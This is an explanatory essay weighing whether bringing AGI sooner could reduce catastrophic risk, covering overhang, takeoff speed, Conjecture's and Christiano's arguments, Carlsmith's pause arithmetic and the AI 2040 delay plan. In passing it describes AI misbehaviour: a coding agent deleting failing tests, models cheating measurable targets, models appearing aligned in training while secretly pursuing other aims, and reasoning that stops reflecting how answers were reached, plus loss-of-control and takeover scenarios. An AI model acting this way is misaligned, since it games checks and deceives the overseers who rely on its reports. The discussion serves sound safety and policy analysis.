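# Which ways of shortening AGI timelines might make humanity safer, and how to tell them from harmful acceleration

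## What it means to shorten timelines, and what would count as safer

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. An AGI timeline is the time left until such AI arrives, and shortening it means bringing AGI about sooner than it would otherwise have come. Most people who worry about catastrophe from AI think this is bad, other things being equal, because it leaves less time to work out how to control AGI. Some of them make exceptions for better tests of what AI systems can do, tools that explain how those systems work, or AI that helps with safety research, even where such work also brings AGI closer. A few go further and argue that making progress earlier leaves less of it to happen suddenly later.

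Arguments about these exceptions often go wrong at the start because "acceleration" can mean several different changes, and people who say "safer" may have only one danger in mind.

### The basic terms

There is no agreed test for when AGI has arrived. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines AGI as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) uses a looser phrase, "generally smarter than humans". *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the bar at a well-educated adult and adapts human psychological tests to score models in ten areas, including reasoning, memory and perception. On that scale GPT-4 reached 27% and GPT-5 57%. Both models are now old, but their scores matter because they were uneven, with good results on knowledge and very bad ones on storing long-term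 memories. In May 2026, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* was still proposing a list of the human mental abilities that an AGI would have to match.

One example of AGI would be a system that could take over from a hospital's accountant one day and its statistician the next, and do both jobs as well as they did. If a new training method brings that system in March 2032 instead of June, the method has shortened the timeline by three months. That figure is a little too precise, because a breakthrough in memory, for example, might bring AGI much closer on one definition and hardly at all on another.

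Capabilities are what an AI system can do. Alignment is getting the system to use them for the aims its developers or users intend. For example, a coding agent is an AI system that uses software tools to do a programming job in many steps. The ability to repair a program that fails its tests is a capability. An agent that deletes the tests to make the failures disappear may be just as capable, but it is misaligned.

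Takeoff is the stretch from roughly human-level AI to far stronger AI. The research group AI Impacts describes two ways to time it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, suggested calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, against roughly 3% now, so even this "slow" takeoff would feel very fast to anyone living through it. In arguments about timelines, a "slow" takeoff usually means one that takes years.

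Overhang is capability that existing chips, models or methods could yield but have not yet. Suppose researchers stopped work on AI for ten years while chip makers carried on. When the researchers came back, a training run that once needed a vast data centre might fit on a small cluster of machines, and AI could advance as fast as people could put the unused capacity to work. But the term is ambiguous. In the comments on *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, a forum post about the OpenAI statement, one reader objected that the overhang is largest if AGI comes very soon, since developers would then reach it long before they had spent all they could on computing. Another replied that the relevant overhang is the one that builds up during a delay. Both kinds can exist, but the first suggests that haste is more dangerous and the second that it is safer.

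### Date, speed and order

An acceleration can change when AGI arrives, how fast AI improves around that time, and the order in which abilities and tools appear. For example, developers might get a reliable way to catch a model lying before anyone has a model that lies well. A single advance may make all three changes, and they need not all be good or all be bad.

Forecasters already treat the date AGI arrives and the speed of progress afterward as separate unknowns. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) divides progress into three stages. The first ends when AI can do all of a leading company's coding, the second when AI matches the best human researchers at choosing experiments and learning from them, and the third at superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at virtually every cognitive task. In some simulations the last stage took months. In others progress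 stalled until more computing power was available. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, put the chance of getting from full coding automation to superintelligence at 30% in under a year and 60% in under three. Given this uncertainty, someone who knew when AGI would arrive would still know little about how long people would then have before superintelligence.

The table uses invented numbers to show that the two need not change together. It lists the number of years from today until AI is far stronger than people, and in how many of those years people already have human-level AI.

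| | Fast takeoff (half a year) | Slow takeoff (5 years) |
|---|---|---|
| **Short timeline (AGI in 3 years)** | 3.5 years in all, 0.5 with human-level AI | 8 years in all, 5 with human-level AI |
| **Long timeline (AGI in 10 years)** | 10.5 years in all, 0.5 with human-level AI | 15 years in all, 5 with human-level AI |

Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said many at the company think a short timeline with slow takeoff is safest. Compared with a long timeline and fast takeoff, it gives up seven years before AGI and gains four and a half years after it. That is a good trade only if a year of preparation with human-level AI is worth more than about 1.6 years without it (7 divided by 4.5). A long timeline with slow takeoff is better than both, since it has at least as much time at each stage as any other combination. So a case for shortening timelines has to include some reason to think that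 waiting would lead to a fast takeoff instead of a slow one. It also has to account for the fact that nobody can choose both the timeline and the takeoff speed. A company can bring the date forward by spending more, but takeoff speed depends heavily on how the technology turns out to work.

People say that timelines "got shorter" when a forecaster has only changed a forecast. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for full coding automation from late 2029 to mid-2028. Three months before that, the group's new model had moved the same milestone three to five years later, largely because the forecasters had changed how they modelled AI's contribution to AI research. Neither revision means that anyone made AGI come sooner or later. Showing that a piece of work shortened the timeline requires comparing the world with that work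 to the world without it, where somebody else might have done the same thing a few months later.

### Choosing what comes first

The idea that the order in which technologies arrive matters more than overall speed is called differential technological development, and it comes from Bostrom (2002), *Existential Risks*. Bostrom argued that it is probably impossible to stop everyone from developing a technology with large commercial potential, and that for some technologies, such as destructive robots that copy themselves in the wild, a single breach of a ban could end humanity. But people have some influence over how fast technologies develop and in what order. Bostrom concluded that they should try to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biology, that means developing vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective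 gear and sensors before biological weapons.

In the same passage, Bostrom argues for getting superintelligence early. He wrote that its dangers are ones "we will have to face at some point no matter what", and that a superintelligence could help with other dangers. He compared it with nanotechnology, the source of the self-copying robots. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity runs the full risk from both technologies. Getting superintelligence first would still carry its full risk but would lower the later risk from nanotechnology, because superintelligence would speed up the building of defences.

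The reasoning is sound if the risk from superintelligence is the same whenever it arrives. But if another decade of alignment research would cut that risk, the comparison leaves out a benefit of waiting. The question is then whether waiting removes more danger than it adds, and much of the later disagreement about AGI timelines is about this.

The physicist Michael Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, raised a different doubt, that superintelligence would make matters worse if it helps attackers more than defenders. He suspected that few people today would count work on superintelligence as protective, and wondered whether the label follows whatever danger people are discussing at the time. In 2002 many worried publicly about nanotechnology and fewer about AI. He also showed that technologies in general are hard to sort. A shield against nuclear missiles,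 for example, might make a country feel freer to strike first, even though it looks defensive. Bostrom listed surveillance among the technologies that reduce risk, whereas Nielsen expects it to increase risk by default. Yet Nielsen had come to think it at least plausible that using superintelligence to develop protective technology will prove essential. His doubts do not show that the order of development is unimportant, but they are a good reason to distrust the label "defensive" on any AI advance until someone has traced who would use it and for what.

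Sorting is harder still within AI, because work on safety often makes models more capable. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, illustrated this with three imaginary models. Model A is the starting point. Model B scores better than A on some measure of safety but is no more capable in general. Model C scores better than A on safety and is also more capable. They called the increase in general ability from A to C a capabilities externality. Truthfulness is one of their examples. Researchers can make a model more truthful by making it more honest, better at judging how sure it should be, or more accurate, but making it more accurate also makes it more capable. Work meant to raise ability can also improve safety. For example, training on large amounts of general data also helps models cope with unusual inputs.

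Hendrycks and Mazeika called the effect of such gains on safety mixed. AI Safety Book's *Safety and General Capabilities* gives a simple example: a more capable language model is better at avoiding harmful answers, but its stronger reasoning may also make it better at deceiving people. When safety researchers shorten timelines unintentionally, it is usually through capabilities externalities.

### What counts as safer

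An acceleration makes humanity safer if it lowers the total chance of human extinction or of a permanent loss of control over AI or over humanity's future. This is close to Bostrom's idea of an existential risk, which, if its outcome is bad, would wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bengio and colleagues describe loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. They also define a passive form, in which people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that they gradually lose control without any system seizing it.

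Misaligned AI is only one possible cause of such an end. In 2023 OpenAI warned that a misaligned superintelligence could do grievous harm to the world, and that an autocratic regime with a decisive lead in superintelligence could too. Terrorists might use AI to design a pandemic. States might go to war over who gets AGI first, or fight with weapons that AI made possible. Bostrom thought humanity could recover from even a conventional world war but was much less sure about an all-out nuclear war, so war counts here according to the chance that humanity would not recover from it.

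We need to add these dangers together because speeding up AGI can lower one and raise another. For example, a government might rush its AI companies to keep a hostile state from reaching AGI first. Suppose this cuts the chance of permanent dictatorship from 4% to 3% but raises the chance of losing control of AI from 10% to 12%. The policy would reduce the danger it was meant to reduce, but increase the total risk by about one percentage point.

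Earlier cures and faster economic growth are benefits of getting AGI sooner, and for some people the main ones, but they matter for safety only to the extent that they make a permanent disaster less likely. By Bostrom's standard, an acceleration can also turn out well and still have been reckless given the evidence at the time. He counted the first atomic explosion as an existential risk because some people then feared it might ignite the atmosphere, although physicists now know it could not have.

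### The position in December 2026

AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they do a growing share of the research that goes into their successors. Fortune (2026) reported in September that the number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI had reached its highest level since the company began tracking it in January 2025. Several teams had stopped holding office hours for researchers with technical problems because agents handled much of that work. People still set the priorities and decided whether to scale up, pause or release a system. More than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and researchers delegated very little high-level planning. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* raises the question of whether the whole field should slow down as it nears AI that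 can improve itself.

AI agents that can run experiments have changed the value of an extra month before AGI. In 2015, a month's delay gave people time to think about systems that nobody had built. A month now gives safety researchers time to work with these agents, though teams trying to make AI more powerful have them too. The agents also make it harder to change when AGI arrives without changing how fast AI improves afterward, because better coding agents bring AGI closer and are likely to speed up whatever follows.

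People who take the danger of AGI seriously hold four main positions on acceleration. Some oppose any deliberate acceleration because they think time before AGI is humanity's scarcest resource. Others argue that faster progress early on uses up overhang, so that AI improves more slowly later, when each step is more dangerous. A third group would reach AGI soon, then pause before full deployment to study it and use it for safety work while people still have control. A fourth would speed up only the capabilities that do more to help people understand and manage AI than to make it dangerous.

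## The case against any deliberate acceleration

Opponents of any deliberate acceleration argue that it is fairly certain to take time away from safety research, whereas its claimed benefits usually depend on guesses about what other developers will do or how AI will improve years from now. They conclude that nobody should bring AGI forward on purpose until researchers have solved alignment, and that anyone who wants an exception must make an overwhelming case for it.

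In 2023, the AI safety company Conjecture argued against deliberate acceleration in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, addressed to people who put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AGI above 10%. It mainly criticized researchers who advance AI because they think more capable systems will help with alignment, and was less concerned with safety work that makes models more capable by accident. It first argued that small early gains in AI capabilities grow into large ones.

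### How much a small early gain matters

Conjecture drew an exponential curve of AI capability and a second curve that got a small push near the start. The second curve reached the first "lethal" AGI much sooner. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher then at DeepMind, asked for equations in the comments and argued that the push on the graph was huge. He said it was worth a third to a half of all the time left before catastrophe, so whoever gave it would have had to match everything the rest of the field could do in that time.

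Under exponential growth, capability C grows in proportion to its current level, so dC/dt = kC. Suppose a discovery suddenly multiplies C by 1 + g. Ordinary growth would have produced the same increase in ln(1 + g)/k years, so the discovery brings every later threshold forward by exactly that much. If capability doubles every year, k is about 0.69, and a 5% gain (g = 0.05) brings AGI forward by 0.07 years, or 26 days, whether AGI was ten years away or two. This is true even though, as Conjecture said, the gap between capability with and without the discovery keeps widening.

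Conjecture answered that if a discovery attracts an extra $2 billion of investment now, and that sum compounds at 20% a year, it will be far more than $2 billion in ten years. The sum would indeed grow to about $12 billion, but if all investment in AI grows at 20% a year, the extra money stays the same share of the total. Added to a base of $20 billion, it puts the field about six months ahead both at the start and ten years later.

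Another commenter suggested that the claim might hold under hyperbolic growth, in which progress speeds up more sharply as capability rises. The simplest version is dC/dt = kC², so doubling capability makes it grow four times as fast. The solution goes to infinity after R = 1/(kC) years, where C is today's capability. Real capability can't become infinite, so R is better read as the time until growth is too fast for the equation to describe. Multiplying C by 1 + g cuts R to R/(1 + g), which saves R(1 − 1/(1 + g)) years. The table shows how much time a 5% gain saves in each model.

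| Years left when the gain comes | Exponential growth, doubling every year | Hyperbolic growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26 days | 174 days (0.48 years) |
| 5 | 26 days | 87 days (0.24 years) |
| 2 | 26 days | 35 days (0.10 years) |
| 1 | 26 days | 17 days (0.05 years) |

Early gains can matter more because the field may be progressing more slowly then, not really because they compound. In the hyperbolic model, the whole field needs almost six months to make 5% progress when ten years are left, but five weeks when two years are left. Under Shah's rule, a discovery shortens the timeline by the time the rest of the field would have needed to make the same progress at that point. He gave the rule for exponential growth, but it holds in both models and in any other where the speed of progress depends only on how capable AI already is.

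Shah's rule fails when a discovery also changes how fast the field grows afterwards. Conjecture raised this possibility too: an impressive model attracts attention and investment that would otherwise have come later. Suppose a striking demonstration permanently raises k by 1%. If AGI was ten years away, it now comes 36 days sooner, and if it was two years away, a week sooner. This is a much better reason to worry about early gains than the graph was, and it suggests that a dramatic product launch may shorten timelines more than a clever technique that few people hear about. The rule may also overstate how much time a sudden gain in capability saves, because chip factories take years to build however good the latest model is. This is part of Christiano's argument that faster progress now means slower progress later.

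The record so far fits the exponential model. The evaluation group METR measures an AI agent's "time horizon", which is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that the agent can complete about half the time. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) note in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that this horizon and the computing power that went into the models have both grown exponentially since 2019. But people did nearly all the research for most of that period. As agents take over more of it, better AI means more and better researchers, so the growth rate should rise, which favours the hyperbolic model.

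Adding AI researchers would probably keep speeding up AI software progress only for a while, because researchers also need computers to run their experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* illustrates the limit with a standard economic formula for combining labour and equipment. In one version, with computing power fixed, AI software could never improve at more than about 32 times its starting pace, however many AI researchers were added. In the same version, a hundred times as many researchers would make progress only about six times as fast.

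If AI-assisted research makes growth somewhat faster than exponential, Conjecture's first argument was stronger in 2015 than it is now. A 5% gain today probably saves weeks rather than months. But hyperbolic growth would also leave people very little time to react to each new level of AI. With one year left, the next doubling of capability would take six months and the one after that would take three.

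### Work that others would do anyway

Researchers often say that their contribution to AI progress hardly matters because somebody else would soon have made the same advance. Conjecture replied that few people work at the cutting edge of machine learning, and that before ChatGPT the market put little pressure on them, so good ideas could go unused for a long time. It also argued that GPT-2 and GPT-3 drew the field towards very large general language models, and that without them researchers might have settled on a quite different and possibly safer approach.

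Its other reply was that when everyone reasons this way, the combined speedup can be much larger than any one team's. If ten safety-minded teams all know the same trick for making models more capable, each may expect another to publish it within a month, and so think that publishing it first would speed things up by only a month. If no one else would find the trick for a year, each team is right about its own effect, but together they bring the trick forward by a year. To avoid this, they would need to decide as a group. The argument loses its force if a company unconcerned about acceleration is also about to find the trick, because then even all ten holding back would delay it by only a month. That seems more likely now than in 2023, at least for ideas that a large search would find, because AI agents are running so many more experiments.

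Shah pointed out that "others would do it anyway" implies only that speeding up AI does little harm, which is not a reason to do it. Someone could use the argument to excuse a safety project that speeds up AI as a side effect, but not to justify work whose whole purpose is to make AI more capable.

Even in hindsight, it is hard to establish how much later an idea would otherwise have come into use. Conjecture's example was chain-of-thought prompting, which means getting a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. According to Conjecture, players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that runs on a language model, knew the technique for a few years before it spread, and the delay "drastically slowed down" progress. Christiano thought instead that the technique caught on when models became good enough to benefit from it, that laboratories would have tried it on mathematics problems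 anyway, and that the delay had almost no effect on timelines. Neither side had measurements, but if Christiano is right, keeping a technique quiet may achieve very little while models are not yet good enough to benefit from it.

### Overhang and the burden of proof

Conjecture objected to proposals to draw out everything that existing models can do so that nobody is caught by surprise later. It argued that using up this overhang of untapped ability itself makes AI more capable, and that researchers have no theory for predicting which capabilities are safe in which model. A technique that is harmless in one system might be dangerous in its successor, and once developers know about it they will build it into every later model. Conjecture compared each advance to rolling a die that becomes more heavily weighted against humanity as AI improves.

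Shah agreed that using up an overhang makes AI more capable, but he said this was how it was supposed to help, so pointing it out was not a rebuttal. I think he was right that Conjecture had identified a downside without comparing it with the benefit.

A third commenter described a case in which using up an overhang would clearly be good. Suppose AGI is certain to arrive in ten years, and a button would make five years of research happen at once, followed by five years with none. Pressing it would give people five extra years with the more advanced systems without changing when AGI arrives. But this works only if nobody uses those systems to make further discoveries or raise more money during the break. Real developers would do both, so using up a real overhang would slow later progress by less than the button does. The main question for anyone who thinks early progress can be safe is how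 much smaller that slowdown would be.

Conjecture's last argument was that the case for acceleration needs unusually strong proof. Investors, journals and the press all reward more capable AI, so people have an incentive to look for arguments that building it is also good for safety. Any one group can also go ahead without asking the rest, so a single group's mistake is enough to cause harm. Suppose ten groups each consider a harmful acceleration, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that it would help. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 65%. If each demands better evidence and cuts its chance of error to 2%, that chance falls to 18%.

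Shah accepted that the wider world puts more effort into arguing for building AI than against it, but denied that this was true of the arguments alignment researchers hear. The only arguments he could find for advancing capabilities were a few paragraphs by Christiano, a short comment of his own and one other short post. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* took the other side and complained of the opposite bias, saying that safety researchers met huge technical problems with enthusiasm but dismissed slowing AI as too hard. Shah also said that his own incentives, such as the opinion of his peers, pushed him towards safety work. The point about incentives seems stronger for AI companies, which earn money from more capable models, than for the researchers Conjecture was addressing, but the arithmetic about ten groups applies to both.

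### What a year of delay is worth

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, made a more measured case in a 2026 essay on what he calls capability restraint. Some people accept that in some realistic situations humanity will die unless it slows AI down, but still reject slowing down. Carlsmith wrote that their position amounts to "our plan is to die" in those situations.

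Carlsmith also estimated how much a pause would have to reduce AI risk to be worthwhile. He assumed that the whole world could pause AI development and restart it at will, with no side effects. People would still die during the pause, and other disasters could still happen, some of which a safe superintelligence might have prevented. He put the average person's yearly risk of death at 0.75%, and the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at 0.1%. On these figures, waiting another year is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. The lower figure applies to someone who cares only about humanity's survival and future. Carlsmith thinks the first few years of a pause would easily achieve this, but that decades of waiting might not.

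If a year of research would cut the risk from AI from 15% to 14%, bringing AGI forward by a year would add one percentage point of risk from AI and remove about 0.1 points of other risk. Acceleration would need another large benefit to make up the difference.

But the calculation also counts against waiting until researchers have solved alignment. If the risk from AI had fallen to 1% and was dropping by only 0.05 percentage points a year, more delay would do more harm than good, even with alignment unsolved. Carlsmith makes this criticism of people who would lift a pause only after a formal proof of safety or near-universal agreement.

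The most familiar objection to slowing down is that a rival will race ahead regardless. Carlsmith gives an example with two countries. The chance of extinction is 50% if yours builds superintelligence first, 60% if the other does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the other country is rushing, it is safer for yours to rush too. If it isn't, rushing raises the chance of extinction by 40 points. To see how much a country would have to care about winning to rush alone, suppose a future led by your country is worth 1, extinction is worth 0, and surviving through mutual restraint is worth halfway between a future led by your country and one led by your rival. Holding back together is then better than rushing alone as long as a future led by the rival is worth more than about 0.11. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, in which each side does best by cooperating if it expects the other to cooperate.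 Carlsmith concedes that this no longer holds if one government doesn't believe in the danger.

Carlsmith is more worried about algorithms. Treaties can limit chips, because only a few companies make the best ones and large data centres are hard to hide. But better algorithms have recently halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. A pause would probably slow progress on algorithms, since researchers need computers to test ideas. Carlsmith expects an agreement on chips could hold for at least a few years.

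He has other doubts about an international pause. Countries might have to reveal technical secrets to rivals before anyone could approve the next model. Enforcement might give one government or joint project too much power, and democracies might lose their lead to authoritarian states. He still supports serious efforts to make restraint possible, alongside technical work on alignment.

Most of these doubts are about forcing everyone to slow down. A company can choose not to speed up without inspectors or a new world authority. It may fall behind a less careful competitor, but the danger of a global surveillance regime doesn't justify releasing a more powerful model.

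### Holding superintelligence back until 2040

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, sets out a detailed plan for delay. In its scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments agree to hold it back until 2040. The group calls this a recommendation, not a prediction. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* that the delay would give society more time to prepare and to solve the problems superintelligence brings.

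Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, describes it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two countries would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones, and move them to data centres that each side can inspect. They would then gradually raise a shared limit on AI capability until models match the best human experts in the mid-2030s. At that point they would stop and use those models to work on alignment. This resembles the proposal to reach AGI soon and then pause, but Plan A lengthens the timeline because it slows development well before AGI.

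The plan is stricter than current policy but looser than some people want. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would postpone superintelligence until adequate safeguards exist, potentially for decades. Alexander argues against waiting that long because arms treaties tend to collapse, other dangers build up, and better chips and algorithms will eventually let people train dangerous AI on modest equipment. Hidden chips are another problem. The group estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of them, and that a country secretly using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

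That ten-year estimate looks optimistic beside Carlsmith's figures, in which a project with 1.5% of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in about four years if algorithms kept improving at the recent rate. The estimates aren't directly comparable, because catching up with a paused leader is easier than gaining a decisive advantage, and the plan is also meant to slow algorithmic progress. But the ten-year estimate depends heavily on that slowing, which is the part of the plan that inspectors would find hardest to check.

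Readers in the AI Futures Project discussion of the plan raised a related objection, that holding back algorithms while the number of chips grows could let one sudden discovery unlock far more capability than it would today. One reader preferred to restrict chips, which would also slow algorithmic progress, and thought this might gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. Another wanted to limit what researchers may tell each other. Kokotajlo's team replied that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but said it took the idea of a longer pause seriously and that such a pause "might even be better than Plan A".

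### Whether a later AGI leads to a better future

Avoiding an AI takeover does not guarantee a good future, and the date of AGI may affect how well that future goes. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by William MacAskill and Mia Taylor of Forethought, compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automatic by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. For each world, it estimates the chances of avoiding an extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, putting people with good enough values in charge, and avoiding serious mistakes in how those people reflect and bargain. Multiplying the four gives a rough score for how well the future goes if AI does not take over.

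Taylor's score was 0.21 for 2027 and 0.27 for 2035. MacAskill's scores were much lower, at 0.044 and 0.068, mainly because he doubted that people with good enough values would be in charge. Taylor scored 2035 about 30% higher than 2027, MacAskill scored it about 50% higher, and neither scored 2045 above 2027. The main danger in the 2027 scenario is that AI improves so fast that a few people can seize power. The main danger in the 2045 scenario is that China has more influence, because they think China is more likely to concentrate power. They also expect the risk of AI takeover to be lower on longer timelines, although they note that today's models may be unusually safe because they learn from human writing. Conjecture had called the same approach one of the worse ones for safety.

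These scores are weak evidence. MacAskill and Taylor describe some of their inputs as "illegible guesses" and say that on a different day their estimates could have put the shortest timeline first. They were also asking where people should direct their efforts, not whether anyone should delay AI.

That difference matters because some of the advantages of a long timeline come from whatever made it long. If AGI arrives in 2035 because AI research turned out to be hard, progress after AGI will probably be slower too, and governments will have more time to respond. A treaty that held companies back until 2035 would give governments the same years to prepare before AGI, but it would not make the research harder. Once the treaty ended, AI might improve as fast as it would have in 2027, or faster if chips and ideas had piled up in the meantime.

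## The case that earlier progress can make later progress slower

Paul Christiano thinks unused capability can build up even without a treaty, wherever developers neglect something that turns out to matter. In 2023 he gave the example of language model agents, such as coding agents. Companies were then spending billions of dollars on larger language models. If they were spending only millions on agents, and good agent design made a big difference, a little extra money could suddenly make AI much more capable.

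He compared neglected areas like this to "dry tinder". As AI became more profitable, investors would notice agents, and developers would quickly add all the easy improvements to models far more powerful than those of 2023. If developers made those improvements early, while models were still weak, only the hard ones would be left for later.

In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023), Scott Alexander describes a worse version, in which AI finds the neglected improvements itself. An AI somewhat smarter than us could use them to become far smarter without anyone noticing. If people had already found most of the good algorithms, it could improve mainly by getting more computers, which is slow, expensive and hard to hide. Alexander was guessing at how people at OpenAI might reason, and he doubted that the plan would work.

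This argument assumes that agents were weak because too few people had worked on them. If they were weak because the underlying models weren't good enough, extra work in 2023 would have achieved little, and the easy improvements would still have been available when better models came. Christiano accepted that technical factors would determine much of how well agents performed, regardless of spending.

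### How much early progress pays back

Christiano guessed that if better agents brought AI progress forward by one day, later progress would slow by about half a day. The ratio of the later slowdown to the initial speedup is the payback fraction, r, so his guess puts r at about 0.5. AGI would still come about half a day sooner, and people would have one less day with today's AI but about half a day more with much more powerful AI.

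Whether that is a good trade depends on v, the number of days today that one later day is worth. Christiano guessed that v is 2 for technical safety work, and much higher in many cases, because researchers will be able to study failures in systems close to the dangerous ones. He expected v to be higher for policy because governments react mostly to what AI can already do. A day of policy work in 2023 seemed to him much better than two days a few years earlier, and he expected its value to double several more times.

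A day of acceleration takes away one of today's days and later gives back time worth r × v of them, so it helps only if r × v is more than 1. Christiano was sympathetic to values of r from 0 to 0.9. The table shows what those values imply for ten days of acceleration if v is 2.

| Payback fraction (r) | AGI comes sooner by | Later days gained | Their worth in today's days | Net effect in today's days | v needed to break even |
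|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 days | 0 | 0 | −10 | No value is enough |
| 0.5 | 5 days | 5 | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1 day | 9 | 18 | +8 | 1.1 |

His central guesses break even exactly, so they don't make a case for acceleration, but they do suggest that it does less harm than it appears to. Someone who thought r was equally likely to be 0 or 0.9 would use the average, 0.45, and lose one day in ten. But if v is 4, which is plausible for policy on Christiano's view, r only has to be 0.25 to break even.

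A commenter on Hadshar and Lintz (2023), *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, reached the same figure of one half by a different route. Suppose better chips and better algorithms each account for half of AI progress, and researchers stop work on algorithms for six months. Chips keep improving, so three months' worth of progress is immediately available when the researchers return. The pause adds six months at today's level of AI but removes three months at a later, more powerful level. Acceleration does the reverse, removing time at today's level and adding half as much at the later one.

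Christiano pointed out that having AI systems do much of the later safety research raises v but also lowers r, and the two effects cancel. If AI doubles the speed of all research, a later day contains twice as much safety work, so v doubles. But developers would then need only an extra quarter of a day, instead of half a day, to make up for the missing easy improvements, so r halves. A high v therefore needs some other justification, such as governments paying more attention or researchers having more realistic systems to study.

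Christiano thinks acceleration used to have a better balance of benefits and harms than it does now. If humanity had somehow trained GPT-4 in 2012 for $250 million, using more researchers and a larger number of worse computers, he expects that the risk today would be lower. Developers could not have raised spending much further, and AI would already have been using a much larger share of the world's computers, leaving less room for a sudden expansion. But he thought faster progress had probably become harmful on balance around the time of GPT-3, in 2020. Conjecture, which had criticized his argument, replied that it agreed about the change but dated it to GPT-2, a year earlier. By 2023, the two sides largely agreed that general acceleration was harmful but disagreed about how much.

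### Why faster chip production is worse than better software

In a footnote, Christiano added that r must average zero across everything that drives AI progress. If chips, algorithms, investment and the training of new researchers all moved forward by one day, the field would be where it would otherwise have been tomorrow, and AGI would come exactly one day sooner, with no later slowdown. So if earlier progress in one area makes later progress slower, earlier progress in another must make it faster.

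For example, suppose software and chips each account for half of today's progress. If r is 0.5 for software, it has to be −0.5 for chips. Ten days of progress from software then bring AGI forward by five days, and ten from chips bring it forward by fifteen. If v is 2, the software progress breaks even, but with the chip progress people lose the equivalent of twenty of today's days, because they lose ten days now and five later days worth two each.

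Christiano expected r to be above zero in areas with little investment, because they can expand quickly later, and below zero in areas that already have a lot. He thought it was probably positive for all software and for spending on machine learning, but well below zero for improvements in the number and quality of chips. A chip factory built early keeps producing chips during the dangerous period, and if it had not been built, nobody could have built one in time.

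Christiano argued that if AI companies buy every available chip this year, they can train larger models next year, but the next increase has to wait until the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes more chips, and the one after that until it builds new factories. Buying the chips uses up an overhang, whereas paying for extra factories raises the limit that would otherwise have slowed the companies down.

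*Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026) quantifies the worry that computing power would accumulate under Plan A while software stood still. The world's stock of computing power would grow a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040. AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase would make a runaway burst of AI research about five times as fast. A burst that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks if the agreement collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040. A country that broke the agreement could also start using every algorithm the agreement had banned.

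A commenter objected that some research can't go that fast, because adding computers doesn't shorten an experiment that takes a week to give a result. That makes the one-day figure hard to believe, but a burst of a few weeks would still leave governments almost no time to respond. The essay leans towards limiting chips and letting software advance slowly, which fits Christiano's view that chips are the worse thing to speed up. But its argument is about how to slow AI down, so someone can accept everything it says about dry tinder and still have no reason to bring AGI forward.

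### Whether agents work in readable steps

Christiano also thought agents were a safer way to build powerful AI than ever larger models that do everything internally. AutoGPT, a popular agent program from 2023, had a language model write a plan, carry out a step, look at the result and choose the next step, all in ordinary language. Christiano expected such a model to choose steps that people would approve of if they understood the goal. Developers wouldn't have to train it to score highly on a measurable target, which AI systems often learn to do by cheating.

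Better agent design would also let developers reach any given level of ability with a weaker model. Christiano thought this made a model less likely to behave well in training while secretly pursuing other aims, because he linked that danger to the complexity of whatever developers train as a single piece. Readable steps also help with supervision. If an agent plans a drug trial in twenty written steps, a doctor can stop it after reading the fourth.

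Given both reasons, he tentatively guessed that better agents were good on balance. Yet he said he "would strongly discourage" anyone from working on them as a way to make AI safer, because developers were already looking for these improvements and another researcher would make little difference. He was defending people who publish what models can do, since he thought publishing had much larger benefits even if it might speed up agents a little.

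Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that Christiano was describing a kind of agent that developers were unlikely to build. He said AutoGPT didn't work, and he knew of no realistic task on which splitting the job among copies of a model beat writing a good prompt. He expected developers to train agents end to end instead, by putting a model in a complicated environment, rewarding it when the whole task succeeded, and letting it work out its own methods. Habryka thought this would produce systems that were hard to check, and that it was among the worst ways for AI to develop. He also expected models' written reasoning to become a less faithful account of how they reached their answers.

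Christiano predicted that end-to-end training would make at most a marginal difference to performance. He expected models to gain more and more from writing out their reasoning and using tools, and to keep working in steps that at least looked understandable, even if developers trained them end to end.

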